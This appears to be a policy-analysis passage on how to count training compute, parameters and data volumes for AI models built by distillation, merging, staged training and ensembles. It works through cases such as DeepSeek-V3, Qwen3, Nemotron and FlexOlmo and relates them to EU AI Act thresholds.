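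Dividing the teacher's compute by use would stop that trick. If the teacher generates 100 trillion tokens over its lifetime, mostly for paying customers, and 1 trillion of them go to the student, the student's share is 1%, or 2 × 10²⁵ / 100 = 2 × 10²³ FLOP. But nobody can work out the share until the teacher is retired, and a popular teacher would add almost nothing to any student's compute count.

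The last rule, which credits only compute spent for the student's sake, seems the fairest, but it is hard to apply when a teacher is trained for several students. It would count all the training of a teacher that exists only to make one student, and none of the training of a commercial model that the student's developer happened to use. But if a company trains a teacher to make four students, it would still have trained the teacher for any three of them. If the test is whether the compute would have been spent without this student, each of the four is credited with nothing, although all the training was done for their sake. If the test is whether the compute was spent for students in general, the rule has to credit it to each of them in full or divide it, which brings back the earlier problems.

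Such mixed cases are probably the most common. Busbridge and colleagues found that training the student directly always gave a lower loss than training a teacher and distilling it, when the budget included the teacher's training. Distillation was more efficient only if a teacher already existed or had other uses, and even then only up to a certain amount of compute. A developer who acts on this will rarely train a teacher for just one student. The rule also relies on what a company says about its plans, and a company that wanted a lower total could offer the teacher for sale and call it a product.

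So only full crediting and no crediting give a student a compute total that is fixed once its training ends and doesn't depend on other models or anyone's intentions.

### When the teacher belongs to someone else

All of this assumes that somebody knows the teacher's figures. A company that distils its own model knows them, but a developer who buys access to another company's model usually sees only its outputs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) on adversarial distillation (distillation by people who misuse such access) says that the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs those people can obtain and how much compute they have for training. The student's developer knows both quantities but generally doesn't know the teacher's parameter count or training compute.

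A rough guess at the compute for the teacher's forward passes is often good enough. Suppose the developer of the 30-billion-parameter student knows only that an outside teacher has between 50 billion and 1 trillion active parameters. Writing 1 trillion tokens then took the teacher between 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Despite this twentyfold range, the student's total, excluding the teacher's training, is between 1.9 × 10²⁴ and 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the European threshold. The range widens if the teacher reasons at length before answering and the service shows only the answer.

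Guessing the teacher's training compute is riskier, because under full crediting that figure alone can determine whether the student's total exceeds the threshold. Full crediting could still work without the exact number. The developer only needs to know that the teacher's training exceeded the threshold to conclude that the student's total does too. A regulator that has the teacher's figure could also supply it. Dividing the teacher's training compute among all its students isn't feasible for an outside teacher, because the student's developer can't know how many other students there are, and the teacher's owner may not know either.

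The developer does know what it paid for the outputs. Someone who measures development in money can include that bill, part of which presumably goes towards training the teacher. But the developer can't calculate the number of operations from the bill alone, because prices also reflect profit margins, discounts and the efficiency of the provider's chips.

The choice of outside teacher can also distort the total. Lambert says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising model, and that teams which publish their training data have struggled to use the strongest ones. Under full crediting, a developer who tried a huge teacher and got a worse student would have to report a much higher total.

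### DeepSeek's disputed total

The best-known argument about these costs concerns DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the cost of training as $5.576 million. That is 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

| Stage | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 |
| Extending the context | 119,000 |
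| Post-training | 5,000 |

The figure is believable as a count of the student's own training. V3 uses 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the standard formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a different formula and gets 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 2.5 million GPU hours.

The report explicitly excludes earlier research and test runs from the figure, so it isn't the full cost of developing V3. Denain and Wu, who write for Epoch AI, point out that before a final training run, developers run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release.

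V3 also had teachers. The report says DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into it from "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models". According to the survey *DeepSeek* (2025), V3's 1.5 million fine-tuning examples came from expert models derived from internal versions of R1, and from the older DeepSeek-V2.5 for tasks that need no reasoning. The cost table has no separate line for training any of these teachers.

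How much the R1 teacher would add depends on its ancestry. The R1 that DeepSeek later published started from V3-Base, which is V3 before post-training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, report that the preliminary model R1-Zero took 512 chips for 198 hours, R1 itself took the same chips for about 80 hours, and the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 GPU hours. This makes about 147,000 GPU hours, or 5% of what V3-Base took. (Epoch AI had estimated that reinforcement learning for R1-Zero alone used a fifth of the compute for pre-training.)

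If V3's internal teacher was similar to the published R1 and was also trained from V3-Base, counting all of the teacher's training raises V3's total from 2.79 to about 2.94 million GPU hours. Adding the totals for V3 and R1 would give 5.7 million, but that counts V3-Base twice. If the teacher instead started from an older base model, a full count would also include that model's pre-training. In either case, V2.5's training would have to be added.

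The dispute over outside teachers involves much larger amounts. In a memo to a US House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI" and other US laboratories (Taipei Times, 2026). In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI call the $5.6 million figure "misleading" because it omits the true cost of the data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation.

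The agencies don't define this "true cost". It could mean the bill for the outputs, the compute that produced them or the cost of developing the teachers, and these differ enormously. In the campaign it disclosed in February 2026, Anthropic counted over 150,000 exchanges between DeepSeek and Claude, as well as 3.4 million for Moonshot AI and 13 million for MiniMax, two other Chinese companies. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens. On the same assumption, DeepSeek got 1.5 to 3.75 billion. A teacher with 400 billion parameters (Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size) would need at most 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to generate DeepSeek's tokens, less than 0.1% of the compute that went into V3. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the bill would be under $60,000. The campaign probably served a later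 model than V3, but it gives an idea of the scale. Counting only the outputs would hardly change DeepSeek's figure, while counting the full training of even one frontier teacher could multiply it.

Little of the agencies' evidence applies to the original $5.6 million figure. Most of the teachers on their list for V3 and R1, including OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, came out after the report that gave that figure, so they can only have contributed to later versions of the two models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time, but the advisory doesn't give the number of tokens DeepSeek took from each.

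Guo and colleagues write that the pre-training data for V3-Base consisted of ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberate use of synthetic data. They concede that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. This leaves open what went into fine-tuning. If OpenAI's models did act as a teacher in this way, no accounting rule could handle their compute well, because DeepSeek did not commission the text and does not know how much of it there was.

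Newer accusations also lack supporting records. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reported claims from anonymous sources that both companies had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, for their latest releases. Nobody has published server logs, account records or training data to support this, and Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation. Similar outputs don't prove that one model learned from another, as the article notes. A regulator would need the provider's logs or the student's training data to establish that Astra was a teacher before crediting any of its compute to these models.

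## How does the count work when models are built in a chain?

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 form a short chain, in which V3-Base became R1 and a model from the R1 series helped to train V3. Many recent models come from longer chains. Their developers continue training an older model, distil it into a smaller one, and use both to write or check data for the next. As with merged models, the compute behind the last model in a chain is the sum of all the training runs in its lineage, with each run counted once. But whether to include a teacher's training matters more as the chain grows.

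### Training the same weights in stages

When a developer keeps training the same weights, each stage adds to the total. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes three stages of pre-training for Alibaba's Qwen3 models: over 30 trillion tokens of general text, about 5 trillion with more science, code and synthetic data, and hundreds of billions from long documents. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has 22 billion active parameters, so training it on all 36 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

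Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) has a longer list. Nemotron 3.5 Super has 12 billion active parameters and starts from the weights of the earlier Nemotron 3 Super. Its main stages before post-training were:

| Stage | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from a larger model | 1 trillion | 7.2 × 10²² |
| Indian languages | 100 billion | 7.2 × 10²¹ |
| Longer contexts | 35 billion | 2.5 × 10²¹ |
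| Software engineering | 65.4 billion | 4.7 × 10²¹ |
| Recovery of long-context ability | 9 billion | 6.5 × 10²⁰ |

The stages total 8.7 × 10²² FLOP by the standard formula, which omits the extra compute for long contexts. The compute used to train Nemotron 3 Super is in addition to this total.

Developers can also shrink a model between stages by pruning it, which means removing the layers or neurons that seem to matter least. Pruning takes little compute, and the remaining weights still come from the earlier training. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) describes a model that its developers pruned three times, with more training after each cut. The three versions had 19, 10 and 4.5 billion active parameters and trained on 1 trillion, 200 billion and 200 billion tokens. That training took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP in all, not counting the original model's training. A report that covered only the last step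 would include 4% of that total.

A chain can also branch. In *Ministral 3* (2026), the French company Mistral pruned its 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1 to 14, then 8, then 3 billion parameters. After each pruning, it trained the model on short contexts. It then trained one copy on long contexts and pruned another to start the next model. The 8-billion model's lineage therefore includes the 14-billion model's short-context training but not its long-context training.

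### Distilling again and again

In repeated distillation, each student can start from fresh weights and then serve as the next student's teacher. Take a first model that cost 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and three generations of students at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, including the teacher's forward passes. The totals depend on which earlier training counts:

| Model | All ancestors count | Only the immediate teacher's own run counts | No ancestors count |
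|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Student 1 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Student 2 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Student 3 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ |

If all ancestors count, Student 3's total equals the compute used in the whole chain, because every run fed into it. If none count, each student stays at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the European threshold, however long the chain gets.

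Counting only the immediate teacher is easy to exploit. A developer could insert a throwaway student between the large model and the product, which would reduce the product's total from 2.3 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Other rules applied one step at a time may have a similar weakness, including the European Commission's one-third test for companies that modify someone else's model.

Counting all ancestors has the opposite problem, because the total can only rise along a chain, even when the models get worse. The total for the smallest Ministral model includes all the training of its parent, Mistral Small 3.1, plus several later stages. Yet the model scores 70.7 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while its parent scores 81.0. The higher total is correct as a record of the work done, but it ranks the two models in the wrong order for anyone looking for the most capable ones.

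Mistral Small 3.1 also enters the Ministral lineage twice, as the source of the starting weights and of the outputs that every child learned from during pre-training, but it counts only once. If each student in the table took both its starting weights and its training data from its predecessor, adding the predecessor's total once for each route would double the inherited compute at every generation. Student 3's total would then be 1.81 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over six times the correct figure.

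When a model supplies both weights and outputs to a new model, its training counts even under a rule that ignores teachers, because the new model started from its weights. The dispute over crediting teachers matters only when a teacher supplies outputs alone, as Mistral Medium 3 did when the developers fine-tuned the Ministral models to follow instructions.

Nvidia's smaller model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, takes most of its weights from the older Nemotron 3 Nano and had Nemotron 3 Super as its teacher. But Lightning also has a small component that drafts several tokens ahead to speed up generation, and Nvidia initialized it with a pruned version of the same component from Super. Under a strict rule about weights, that one component would add all of Super's training to Lightning's total. A sensible rule would need a minimum contribution for weights as well as for outputs.

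Several teachers can also share an ancestor with their student. In one experiment in *Data-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student learns from three specialist teachers, and all four models start from the same checkpoint. If training the checkpoint took B units of compute, each teacher's extra training took R, and the student's own training took S, the full total is B + 3R + S. Adding the teachers' totals to the student's gives 4B + 3R + S, which counts the checkpoint four times.

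### Loops in which models make the data

A model can also generate or filter the training data for its successor, which then does the same for the next one. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), such loops can destabilize training and reduce performance, so a longer chain does not guarantee a better model.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains the idea with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. The program played 25,000 games against itself, using its neural network thousands of times in a search for good moves. The developers then trained the network to predict the choices of the slower search, and repeated the process. At 25,000 games per round, 29 million games take about 1,160 rounds. Each round starts from the weights the previous round produced, so the final network's total counts every round once, including both the training and the games. Counting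 only the weight updates would omit all the forward passes used to play the games.

In the Qwen3 pipeline, older Qwen2.5 models extracted text from PDF documents, cleaned it, and generated trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code. During post-training, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct removed unsuitable questions, labelled the rest by subject and later graded answers, while QwQ-32B generated worked solutions. An intermediate version of Qwen3 then generated some of Qwen3's own training data. This adds only the compute used for generation, because the intermediate version's training is already in the total.

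Generating the data probably took little compute. Even if a model with 72 billion parameters had written 3 trillion tokens, it would have used 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 9% of the pre-training compute of the largest Qwen3 model. Training the older models took much more. The Qwen3 corpus has twice as many tokens as the Qwen2.5 corpus, which implies that Qwen2.5-72B was trained on about 18 trillion tokens, using 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all of that compute toward the largest Qwen3 model would raise its total from 4.8 × 10²⁴ to about 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over the European threshold, before adding any of the other models that helped. Counting Qwen2.5-72B once each for removing, labelling and grading would give 2.8 × 10²⁵. The smaller Qwen3 models also have Qwen2.5-72B in their lineage by another route, because they learned from larger Qwen3 models that were built with its help.

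Full crediting counts all of a helper model's training compute, however little the helper contributed, and this matters most when many models each do a little. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using many open models to clean, rewrite, solve, verify and filter data, partly so that no single model's quirks would dominate. Full crediting would add the training compute of all of these models. Casper and colleagues' exemption for freely available resources would remove most of this, leaving the compute the developers used to run the models.

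Generating training data can take a lot of compute when a developer generates much more than it uses. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model writes several answers to each question, checks them, and trains on those that pass. If it writes 16 answers, checks each one four times at similar length, and trains once on a single answer, it generates 80 texts for each one it trains on. At 2 operations per parameter per token for generation and 6 for training, producing the data takes about 27 times as much compute as training on it, not counting the compute used to read the answers when checking them.

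Compute spent generating training data can be hard to assign to a model, as with Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super. Nvidia used Google's Gemma-4-31B-it to generate about 2.5 trillion tokens of text in twelve Indian languages. This took at least 1.55 × 10²³ FLOP, about 20 times the compute of the training stage Nvidia made the text for. But that stage used at most 10 billion of these tokens, which account for 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Nvidia is releasing the whole corpus for others to use, so most of it is more like a separate product than waste from training Super. It therefore seems reasonable to count toward Super only the part it used, plus the failed drafts behind that part. A developer that generated the same surplus and threw it away would have a weaker case for leaving it out.

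Models can also share a dataset, as they can share an ancestor model. The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the developer Arcee, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Two smaller Trinity models trained on the same mix of 10 trillion tokens. A total for the pair should count the work of making that mix only once.

### Several models at work together

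Developers can combine models without further training. A router sends each request to one of several models, an ensemble runs several and combines their answers, and a verifier checks another model's output. As with a merged model, the system's training compute is the total for all the runs that produced its models, with shared runs counted once. Three unrelated models trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would together exceed the European threshold, but three lightly fine-tuned copies of one such model would not, because their shared training run counts only once.

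A system can improve without any increase in its total training compute. Nvidia had five copies of Nemotron 3.5 Super attempt each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and used the same model to pick the best attempt. The score rose from 62.7% to 71.9%. On three software tests where the model made three attempts, selection added only 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points. In the five-attempt version, compute per task rose at least fivefold, and the model also made around 50 comparisons per task, reading two attempts for each.

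This is inference compute, the work of running a trained model. It grows with every request, so its total isn't fixed when training ends. Processing a token takes about a third as many operations in inference as in training, so inference compute exceeds training compute once the model has processed about three times as many tokens as it was trained on, regardless of its size. For Qwen3, that is about 108 trillion tokens. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a ratio of about 1 to 4 between training and inference compute, which would mean about 12 tokens processed in inference for each training token.

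Adding the two quantities gives a poor measure of capability. If the sum includes all inference so far, a popular model gets a higher total than an identical unpopular one. If it includes only one answer, inference disappears: 10,000 tokens from the largest Qwen3 model take 4.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and 10,000 times that is still only a millionth of its pre-training compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* therefore proposes a weighted sum of logarithms:

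score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

A tenfold increase in either quantity then raises the score by a fixed amount. Ord cites estimates that ten times the inference compute on a task can help as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute, which would put b between about 0.5a and a. If that held over four tenfold steps, 10,000 times the inference compute would be worth 81 to 10,000 times the pre-training compute. Ord's example, in which a 10²⁴ FLOP model performs like a 10²⁷ FLOP one, is within this range. He adds that gains often level off after a few tenfold steps. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that reasoning models matched ordinary models trained with ten times as much compute on certain science and mathematics benchmarks, a smaller measured effect than in Ord's example.

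### Whether a model threshold reaches the system

Taken literally, a threshold for a model's training compute applies to each model in a system separately. Ansari finds that the European threshold, the revoked American one and the emerging British approach all base obligations on training compute and do not address inference. *The Inference Gap*, a conference paper, warns that developers can therefore reach frontier capabilities without extra oversight by combining training runs below the threshold with heavy inference.

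The boundary between a model and a system also depends partly on packaging. If a developer joins three networks and a router into one file, a regulator could call the result a merged model and add up the networks' training compute. If the developer serves the same networks from three files, they look like three models, although they process every request in the same way. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that developers could claim to have spread their compute across several models. Casper and colleagues' proposed rule avoids this problem by counting the compute of a "system", which can contain several models and other software.

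But adding up training compute across a system can also mislead. A company that puts ten unrelated translation models behind one menu might exceed 10²⁵ FLOP without having built anything more capable than its best translator. To the extent that training compute predicts capability, it does so because it all goes into one set of weights, which isn't true of models that only share an interface. Ord points out that models with large training runs also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems are still likely to contain such a model. A threshold for single models would cover those systems, but it would miss a system that gets its abilities from many smaller models or from very heavy inference.

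*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) doubts that the line between training and inference will remain a reliable boundary. Repeatedly training models on data they generate already blurs it. Under a broad rule, the compute a model uses to check answers counts as training compute when the checks are used to select training data, but not when the same checks are done for a customer. If the developer later trains on the customer's checked answers, someone has to decide whether to add the compute used for those checks to the total.

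## How do merging and distillation change the number of parameters?

A parameter count describes only the finished model, whereas training compute builds up over the model's whole history. Developers can make models of quite different sizes from the same parents, as the table shows for two parents with 10 billion parameters each. The table assumes that 6.5 billion of each parent's parameters are in its feed-forward parts, which process each token separately. That is roughly the proportion in Meta's Llama 2 7B.

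| Method | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the weights | 10 | 10 |
| Stacking three quarters of each parent's layers | 15 | 15 |
| Stacking all the layers | 20 | 20 |
| Joining the parents as experts, one used per token | 16.5 | 10 |
| Joining the parents as experts, both used | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Ensemble that picks one model | 20 | 10 |
| Ensemble that runs both | 20 | 20 |
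| Training a student on their outputs | any size | any size |

(The figures for stacking are slightly too high, because a stacked model needs only one set of embeddings.)

An ensemble keeps every model whole, so its parameter count is the sum of theirs, and a full stack has nearly that many. A model made by averaging weights is the same size as one parent, and a distilled student can be any size its developer chooses.

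### Stacking layers

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, built a 48-layer model from two copies of the 32-layer Mistral 7B. They removed the last 8 layers from the first copy and the first 8 from the second, then stacked the second copy's remaining 24 layers on top of the first's. The new model has 10.7 billion parameters, about 50% more than Mistral 7B.

Keeping all 64 layers would have sent the output of layer 32 into a copy of layer 1, which had only received embeddings. With the cuts, layer 24 feeds a copy of layer 9, a smaller jump. Even so, the stacked model at first performed worse than the model it came from. After further pre-training, it averaged 66.0 on six benchmarks, against 61.0 for Mistral 7B.

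Layers 9 to 24 of Mistral 7B appear twice in the stack, so before the further training, the 10.7 billion parameters held only about 7 billion distinct values, all from Mistral 7B.

Developers can also insert new layers between the old ones, with weights based on the neighbouring layers. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) calls this interpolation. In either case the developer decides how many layers to add, so the parents' sizes alone don't determine the size of the result.

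### Joining models as experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several feed-forward parts, called experts, and a small router that picks some of them for each token. The experts share everything else, including the attention parts that bring in information from other tokens. If the shared parts hold S parameters, each expert holds F, and the router picks k of the n experts, then

total = S + nF

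active = S + kF

The router's own parameters are too few to matter.

Several research groups have built such models from separately trained ones. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) trained three copies of Llama 2 7B, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They kept the feed-forward parts of these three and the original as separate experts, averaged all other parameters, and trained the joined model further. An ensemble of four 6.7-billion-parameter models would have 26.8 billion parameters, but the joined model has 19.7 billion because it stores the shared parts only once. It uses 11.1 billion for each token if the router picks two experts. (These figures imply that S is about 2.4 billion and F about 4.3 billion.) Compared with the original model, the joined model has almost three times as many parameters in total and about two thirds more active parameters.

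The active parameter count also depends on how many experts the router picks. Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried routers that pick one, two or all four, which makes 6.7, 11.1 or 19.7 billion parameters active out of the same total.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, combined eight experts based on a 7-billion-parameter model into one model with 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active when it uses four experts. Its score on the MMLU knowledge test rose as they activated more experts, up to four, and then levelled off. A data owner can withdraw by having its expert removed, which would lower the total by a little over 4 billion parameters.

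A merged model's name can overstate its size. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) describes a "5×7B" model that probably has about 24 billion parameters, rather than the 35 billion its name suggests, because it has five experts but only one set of shared parts. This estimate assumes that its parameters divide as FlexOlmo's do, which is likely since both use the Olmo 2 architecture.

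Joining models adds parameters and averaging them doesn't, but joining can produce a much better model. Morrison and colleagues trained their specialists for a long time on different subjects. Averaging the full weights of models trained this way lowered the overall score from the starting model's 31.3 to 6.5, while the joined model scored 49.1. A system with more parameters doesn't always score higher, though. In Shi and colleagues' test with four models, an ensemble storing about 28 billion parameters scored 43.4, and the joined model, with about 20 billion, scored 47.8.

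*Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) presents a way to join models without training them on all their subjects together. The models must have the same architecture because the method averages their shared parts.

### Raising the count without new training

Upcycling turns a single dense model into a mixture of experts by copying its feed-forward parts. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives an example in which the developer splits each feed-forward part into two halves and copies both, making four experts. At first, the router picks one copy of each half, so the new model's output is exactly the same as the old one's. With the proportions of Llama 2 7B, this would raise the total from 6.7 to 11 billion parameters without changing the active count. The extra parameters become useful only when training makes the copies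 differ.

A model's total parameters can far exceed its active parameters. *Marco-MoE* (2026) describes experiments on upcycling a dense model into one with 17 billion total parameters and 0.8 billion active.

### Adapters, shared weights, pruning and precision

An adapter is a small set of new weights that a developer trains while leaving the original model unchanged. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a common type of adapter is the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. It adds 131,072 parameters to the original 16.8 million, or 0.8%. The developer can then add the product into the original matrix, which brings the count back to 16.8 million. A developer who instead keeps fifty separate adapters, and switches between them, has to store about 40% more parameters than the original matrix contains.

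When experts share weights, the parameter count is less clear, because the shared weights could be counted once or once per expert. In *MASKerade* (2026), all the experts use the same frozen feed-forward weights, and each has a learned mask that marks which connections it uses. Counting the weights once seems more accurate, since a mask needs only one bit per weight, while the weight itself typically takes 16.

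Pruning whole layers or neurons lowers the parameter count. If the developer only sets individual weights to zero, the count depends on whether you include the zeroed weights.

Reducing numerical precision shrinks the storage a model needs but doesn't change its parameter count. For example, 37 billion parameters take up 74 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 18.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The European Commission treats compute similarly, counting every operation equally whatever its precision.

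### Why the compute formula fails on finished models

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, P is the number of parameters in use during training. A model made from other models may end up with a parameter count that no training run used.

Suppose the two parents of 10 billion parameters are unrelated and each trained on 1 trillion tokens. Together they used 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and combining them adds practically nothing. Someone who knows only the finished model's total size and the 2 trillion tokens behind it would get these results:

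| Finished model | Total parameters (billions) | 6PD (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Average, pruned to half its size | 5 | 6 × 10²² |
| Average | 10 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Joined as experts | 16.5 | 2 × 10²³ |
| Stack of all layers | 20 | 2.4 × 10²³ |

The same training went into all four models, but the formula is right only for the average, because the average is the same size as the models that were trained. The formula would be right even if the average were useless, as averages of unrelated models usually are.

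More generally, if run i trained Pᵢ parameters on Dᵢ tokens, the correct total is the sum of 6PᵢDᵢ over all the runs, whatever the final size. Using the final size P for every run instead multiplies the result by

P / P̄, where P̄ = Σ PᵢDᵢ / Σ Dᵢ

P̄ is the average number of parameters during training, weighted by tokens. The shortcut therefore overstates the compute of models that grew after most of their training. It understates the compute of models that shrank, such as the smallest Ministral model, which has 3 billion parameters but descends from a model with 24 billion.

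FlexOlmo shows how large the error can be in a real model. Its training had three parts:

- The base model, with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, which took 4.2 × 10²² FLOP.
- The experts trained on 400 billion tokens in all. Each trained alongside a frozen copy of the base model's feed-forward parts, so about 11.5 billion parameters were active. This took at most 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, and probably less, because frozen weights need no gradients of their own.
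- Router training used 5 billion tokens and at most 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

That makes about 7 × 10²² FLOP. The estimate of 4.2 × 10²² FLOP for the base model fits the hardware figures. The model trained for three days on 512 H100 chips, which could have performed 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP in that time at peak speed, so the estimate implies a plausible utilisation of 32%.

Applying the formula to the finished FlexOlmo model, with 37 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, gives 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, more than four times the true figure. Using only the 20 billion active parameters still gives 1.7 × 10²³. Both shortcuts wrongly put FlexOlmo above 10²³ FLOP. This could matter legally, because the Commission takes training compute above that level as a sign that a language model is a general-purpose AI model, and so subject to the AI Act's rules for such models.

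Active parameters are still the right count for estimating the training compute of a run that trains a mixture of experts from start to finish. The Marco-MoE experiments used 100 billion training tokens and 0.8 billion active parameters, which gives about 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Using the total of 17 billion parameters would make the estimate 21 times as large.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues' experiments also include two models that have the same final size but were trained differently. Both have 19.7 billion parameters, of which 11.1 billion are active. One is the joined model described above, and the other is an upcycled Llama 2 7B that trained as a mixture of experts throughout. After Llama 2's own training, the joined model processed 533 billion tokens and the upcycled one 252 billion. Applying 6PD to the active size makes the joined model's extra compute 2.1 times the upcycled model's. But 453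 billion of the joined model's tokens went through separate models of 6.7 billion parameters, so the true ratio is about 1.4. The joined model still used 8% less chip time, partly because separate training runs spend less time exchanging data between chips.

Adapters can lead to the opposite error. Suppose a developer trains 70 million adapter parameters inside a model of 7 billion. Putting only the trained parameters into the formula gives 4.2 × 10⁸ operations per token. But the forward pass still goes through the whole model, and so does most of the backward pass, which skips only the step that calculates changes to the frozen weights. The true figure is about 4 × 7 billion = 2.8 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, nearly 70 times as many.

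### Where the EU AI Act mentions parameters

The AI Act mentions a specific number of parameters in recital 98, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law but don't impose duties themselves. It says that "models with at least a billion of parameters", trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale, should count as having significant generality. (Self-supervision means learning from the data itself, for example by predicting the next token.)

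The European Commission converted the one-billion-parameter test into a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, because developers typically use roughly that much compute to train a model of that size on a large amount of data. The two tests can give different results. One of the Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the compute threshold. Neither test is final, because the Commission can look at what a model does.

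Recital 98 doesn't specify whether its threshold of one billion parameters refers to total or active parameters. A model like those in the Marco-MoE experiments, with 17 billion total parameters and 0.8 billion active ones, would meet the threshold only if total parameters are counted. The Commission defines P in the compute formula as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for some dense models, where the two counts are the same.

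Parameters also appear in Annex XIII, which lists what the Commission must consider when deciding whether to designate a model as having systemic risk. As reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, the list starts with "the number of parameters of the model", followed by the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute, and the types of input and output. It sets no minimum number of parameters and doesn't distinguish total from active ones, so the Commission can give the number little weight for an upcycled or stacked model. It should do so, because a developer can add billions of parameters by copying layers without changing the model's answers.

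## Can training-data volumes be added?

Annex XIII also lists the quality or size of the dataset. "Size" can mean the number of tokens processed, including repeats, or the number of distinct tokens, with each piece of text counted once. Neither number measures how much useful information a model got from its data, although that matters most for its abilities.

Tokens processed add up like compute, with each run in the lineage counted once. Distinct tokens add up only if the corpora have no text in common. Two corpora of 10 trillion tokens that share 8 trillion contain

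10 + 10 − 8 = 12 trillion distinct tokens

If a developer trains one model on each corpus and then joins the two models as experts, their training processed 20 trillion tokens in total, but only 12 trillion of those were distinct.

Corpora can overlap even when models have no shared ancestor. Two companies that start from different random weights may still train on many of the same web pages. Their models' training compute can then be added in full, but adding their distinct token counts would count the shared pages twice.

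### Why overlap is hard to measure

Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, combined public web corpora in three languages and removed near-duplicate documents:

| Language | Sum of the corpora (billions of tokens) | After removing near-duplicates | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 300.9 | 177.8 | 41% |
| Turkish | 307.2 | 167.6 | 45% |
| Hindi | 130.3 | 76.2 | 42% |

Some of the reduction comes from repeats within a single corpus. For Arabic, the paper gives how much text appears in two, three or more corpora. If copies of a document are about equally long, repeats across corpora account for roughly 88 of the 123 billion tokens removed.

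These figures depend on what counts as a near-duplicate. Alrashed and Orabona's program breaks each document into overlapping fragments of five characters. If A and B are the sets of fragments in two documents, their similarity is

s = (number of fragments in both A and B) / (number of fragments in A or B)

Pairs with a similarity of at least 0.8 count as near-duplicates. The Arabic corpora contain 283 million documents, which make about 4 × 10¹⁶ pairs, far too many to compare one by one. The program therefore reduces each document to 112 numbers, arranged in 14 blocks of 8, and checks only pairs that agree on a whole block. The chance that it checks a given pair is

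1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The program detects about 92% of pairs at the similarity threshold of 0.8, so it misses some. It can also remove too much. If document A resembles B, and B resembles C, it groups all three and keeps only one, even if A and C are less than 80% similar.

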